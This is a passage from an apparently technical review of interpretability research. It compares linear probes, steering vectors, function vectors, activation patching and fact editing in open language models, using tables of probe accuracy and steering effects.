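In the two-coordinate example, this gives $w_\lambda \propto (\lambda + 9,\; -9)$. The direction tends to $(1, -1)$ as $\lambda$ approaches zero, is $(2, -1)$ at $\lambda = 9$, and is close to $(1, 0)$ when $\lambda$ is very large. A ridge probe fitted to two classes has exactly this form, so a stronger penalty moves its direction towards the mean difference. This fits Emneby and colleagues' finding that a heavily regularised probe gave a much better direction for interventions than an unregularised one.

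Sadeghi and Becker mainly studied truthfulness and sentiment, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was". They compared all directions at the same KL divergence on neutral text.

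The table gives $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average variance per coordinate within a class. It gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The probe and steering texts match more closely in the last column.

| Concept | Model | Best probe's AUROC | Steering at $\tau$ | Steering at $10\tau$ | Steering at $100\tau$ | Steering at $\tau$, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
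| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 0.54 |

Probing worked best between $\tau$ and $3\tau$. The mean difference was a much worse probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best at $10\tau$ or beyond in every row. For truthfulness, the direction at $\tau$ had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect, although it was the best probe or close to it.

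Geometry explains much of this gap. The directions at the probe end have a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the KL budget allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large along them as along the mean difference. If only the part of the push along the mean difference changed the behaviour, the truthfulness effect at $\tau$ would be 0.38 in Llama and 0.33 in the other two models. The measured effects are lower than these predictions in Llama and Qwen but almost twice as high in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker attribute the Gemma result to a large part of its mean difference that neither separates the classes nor changes the behaviour.

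They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference had almost no effect. They counted any direction within one standard error of the best as one of the best, so the steering and probe sets could overlap, and they did in four of the 59. Neighbouring layers of one model are not independent tests, but the result is consistent across three model families.

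The best direction for steering is much less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on one half of the test data beat the mean difference by 27–56% on the other half. But the probe's input included up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When the probe was given the steering prompt instead, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, removing an instruction from Gemma's prompt cut the effect of the mean difference by two thirds, so even the direction at $\tau$ steered better than the mean difference. Mean differences are therefore a good default for steering but not always the best choice.

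These experiments also used very small budgets, 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats, compared with about 0.1 in Luo and colleagues' audit. The experiments measured changes in likelihood, which needn't change the model's answer. The best steering direction stayed at $3\tau$ or beyond for budgets from a quarter to four times the original value.

For a third concept, the two uses were harder to tell apart. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown", using the difference between questions a model had never answered correctly in six attempts and questions it had answered correctly at least once. At equal KL divergence, on questions where the models' wrong answers had been inconsistent, the mean difference increased "I don't know" answers by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe's direction increased them by 32, 28 and 18 points. Some of the best probes for this concept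 had larger values of $\lambda$, up to $32\tau$, which may be why they steered so well.

The distinction between reading and changing also determines how to carry a direction from model A to model B. Suppose a matrix $M$ maps A's activations to B's, and $M'$ maps B's to A's. A steering vector $v$ is a change in A's activation, so it becomes $Mv$. A probe $w$ scores B's activations after $M'$ maps them back to A, so it becomes $M'^\top w$. With these rules, probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, and mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect. The probe kept more in 11 of 12 cases, but the two percentages measure different things, and an AUROC near 1 barely changes when a probe gets slightly worse. On a scale that partly corrects for this, the probe kept more in 9 of 12.

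Probing and steering don't contradict each other. A probe scores well by cancelling whatever obscures the concept, while a steering vector works well by changing the behaviour without disturbing much else. They conflict only if someone calls the probe's $w$ "the direction of truthfulness" and expects it to both detect truthfulness and steer the model.

### When one method succeeds and the other fails

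A probe's direction can also fail to steer a model because the label the probe was trained on describes an outcome. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer. It predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote.

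Part of this accuracy may come from detecting difficult questions. On a second set of puzzles, token confidence combined with simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the activations did. But when the probe scored a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, it scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

Steering along probe-derived directions did not improve the model's answers, and neither did the other interventions Kirin tried. If a direction partly tracks how difficult a question is, there is little reason to expect steering along it to make the question easier. The steering directions came from probes in earlier work on the same model, not from the probe with the AUROC of 0.758, so the experiments don't directly test whether that probe's direction can steer the model. Kirin claims this negative result only for the methods and strengths tried.

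Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found the opposite mismatch. The study covered 12 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital, in six models. Each function vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without any. To decode the answer, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to activations from an earlier layer. This shows which tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer.

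Steering counted as successful if the model answered more than 10% of questions correctly, and decoding counted as successful if the right token was among the lens's top ten on more than 10% of questions. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded but the lens failed at every layer. The reverse happened in only three. A small nonlinear probe could decode the answer in five of the ten cases, so the lens had missed some information in those five.

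Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation, not the answer. That would explain why the lens can fail, because it read activations from runs without steering. A vector can make the model carry out a task without containing the answer if later layers can compute it. Consistent with this, function vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the lens could read answers only in layers 28 to 32. Both results can be correct because the lens tests whether the answer is readable in the unsteered model, while steering tests whether the model can be made to produce it.

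### Natural activations and steering vectors

A more direct comparison is to patch an activation from a run that performs a task, then steer towards the same task at the same place. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) did this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They used Qwen2.5-7B to put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English words into Spanish. Each clean prompt had ten correct examples and a query. The counterfactual prompt had the same words but paired the inputs with the wrong outputs, such as "dog → gato" and "cat → perro".

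Their function vectors came from heads selected by patching, three in Qwen and one in Llama. They chose a layer and strength at which the vector worked well, then tested it on 64 new prompts. The table shows how much each intervention on the counterfactual prompt raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. The gain from patching the last token in all later layers counts as 100%. The last four rows use vectors of the same length as the function vector.

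| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Natural activation, chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Function vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural change for the same prompt, enlarged | 61.2% | −10.1% |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 61.3% | 8.5% |
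| Function vector for another task | 66.5% | −2.8% |
| Random direction | 17.5% | −31.6% |

Patching all later layers produced the right answer on every prompt. This is less informative than it sounds, because the patch includes the last layer, whose activation determines the scores for the next token. The scores for the first generated token therefore match those on the clean prompt, whatever the earlier layers compute.

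At the chosen layer, replacing the activation with the natural one had almost no effect. The function vector had a large effect, but it was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Scaled down to natural size, it did almost nothing. Successful steering at this layer therefore did not work by recreating the activation the model has there when it performs the task.

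The way the function vectors were built probably explains some of this. They were built from the outputs of heads that are all in later layers than the one where Shih and colleagues added the vector. On an ordinary run, the natural activation at that earlier layer can't contain those outputs, because the heads haven't run yet. The vector could still resemble a natural activation in some later layer. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant state could be elsewhere, or spread over several activations.

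The effect was more specific to the past-tense function vector in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, none of the four comparison vectors came close to the function vector's 82.4%. In Qwen, three of them did at least as well as the function vector, including one built for a different task. A random direction had a much weaker effect, so the vector's length alone doesn't explain the result in Qwen. Shih and colleagues say specificity depends on the model, but they tested each model on only one task here, so it could equally depend on the task.

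They also tested whether the vectors carry a general signal for "the correct answer". They assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then reversed the assignment. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be the change that steering causes in the score of label 0 minus that of label 1 when label 0 and label 1, respectively, is correct. Then

$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}.$$

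A vector that always raised the correct label by one unit relative to the other would give $g_0 = 1$ and $g_1 = -1$, so $S = 1$ and $T = 0$. One that always raised label 0 by one unit, whatever it meant, would give $S = 0$ and $T = 1$. $S$ was −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama, so steering moved both models slightly away from the correct label. $T$ was −1.09 in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama, so steering also pushed Qwen towards label 1 and Llama towards label 0, regardless of what the labels meant. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%.

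This rules out a general "correct answer" signal, but a vector could still represent "translate into Spanish", because that instruction wouldn't favor one arbitrary label over another.

By contrast, Shih and colleagues constructed a case where an intervention does change the value that the model computes from. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal value of this bit without changing the written token. In cases where this change should alter the result of the next move, the model applied the move to the changed value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. Equally large edits in random subspaces had this effect about 2% of the time. The result also changed when they changed the next move, which would not happen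 if the edit simply pushed the model towards one answer.

Function-vector steering also produced the intended next bit in 64% of cases in the first version, so the two interventions look similar if we compare only their outputs. But steering's change to the activation had a median cosine of only 0.25 with the successful edit, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace where that edit had worked. This shows that the two interventions change that layer differently, but they could still share a mechanism downstream, because later layers may convert one change into the other.

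Patching and steering therefore test different things, so their differing results don't conflict. Patching at one layer tests whether the natural activation there is enough to restore the behaviour, while steering tests whether any change at that layer can produce it. A much larger change often can.

### Whether patching shows where to edit or steer

Researchers first noticed a related mismatch with ROME, a fact-editing method that Kevin Meng and colleagues had applied to layers they chose using patching. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether patching shows which layer to edit and found that it doesn't. Edits often worked well in layers where patching had little effect, and the size of the patching effect barely helped predict where an edit would succeed.

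One reason is that patching changes activations, while editing changes weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that a module can be important in an activation-patching experiment without its own parameters implementing the ability, so it replaces weights instead of activations to look for where the ability originates. A module that only passes on what earlier layers computed will score highly when a researcher patches its output, but changing its weights may not be the best way to change the fact. Conversely, an edit can succeed by creating a new route to the answer, as Makelov and colleagues' analysis of such edits in GPT-2 XL suggests.

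More recent results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, which write by filling in blanked-out tokens rather than strictly from left to right. Patching, disabling MLPs and a gradient-based method all located factual recall in similar layers, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 between patching and the other two methods. In LLaDA, edit success across layers also correlated with the patching results (0.98). But this relationship depended on the model, so the researchers chose where to edit by testing edits directly. Agreement between the three methods is good evidence about where recall happens, but researchers still need to test whether an edit there works.

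Single-layer patching can miss layers where steering works. Shih and colleagues selected layers where the function vector worked well, and patching only those layers did almost nothing. A researcher who used single-layer patching to choose where to steer would have rejected those layers. Nadaf reports better agreement between patching and steering at the level of tasks. On tasks where steering worked well, patching between prompt templates could restore the answer fully at some layer, while on the hardest tasks it restored nothing at any layer. Part of this agreement probably reflects whether the model can do the task at all.

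The contrasting activations themselves may help find the best steering layer in fewer trials. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the individual differences between these activations agreed in direction at each layer, using the last token of the prompt. Steering tended to work better in layers with higher agreement. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement reduced the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by about 40% on average across three model families. Braun had found that agreement predicts which behaviours are steerable, but that raising it with better prompts doesn't help. The two findings are compatible because choosing a layer where the differences already agree is different from making them agree.

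Patching can also help build a steering vector. Mehrafarin and Konstas had models write out their reasoning, then patched each activation from the reasoning into a run that asked only for the answer. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the patched run answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. For each question, they subtracted half the average failed activation from the average recovering one. They replaced the activation at the end of the answer-only prompt with a vector of the same length in this direction. Accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% in Qwen2.5-7B. Using the average failed activation instead lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%.

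Patching and steering are almost guaranteed to agree here. The steering intervention completely overwrites the activation's direction, so it is a form of patching, and it uses averages of activations that had already worked as patches. Assigning the labels also requires knowing the right answer. The results show that a suitable direction exists for most questions, but not that the model could find it unaided.

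In the same study, a linear probe could distinguish recovering from failed activations on questions it had not seen, with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. Yet overwriting the activation with one average direction for all questions in a task did not improve accuracy. Mehrafarin and Konstas infer that the useful direction is specific to each question. However, overwriting the activation also removes its information about the particular question. Adding the shared difference to the existing activation would be a fairer test of whether the direction the probe detects can also steer the model.
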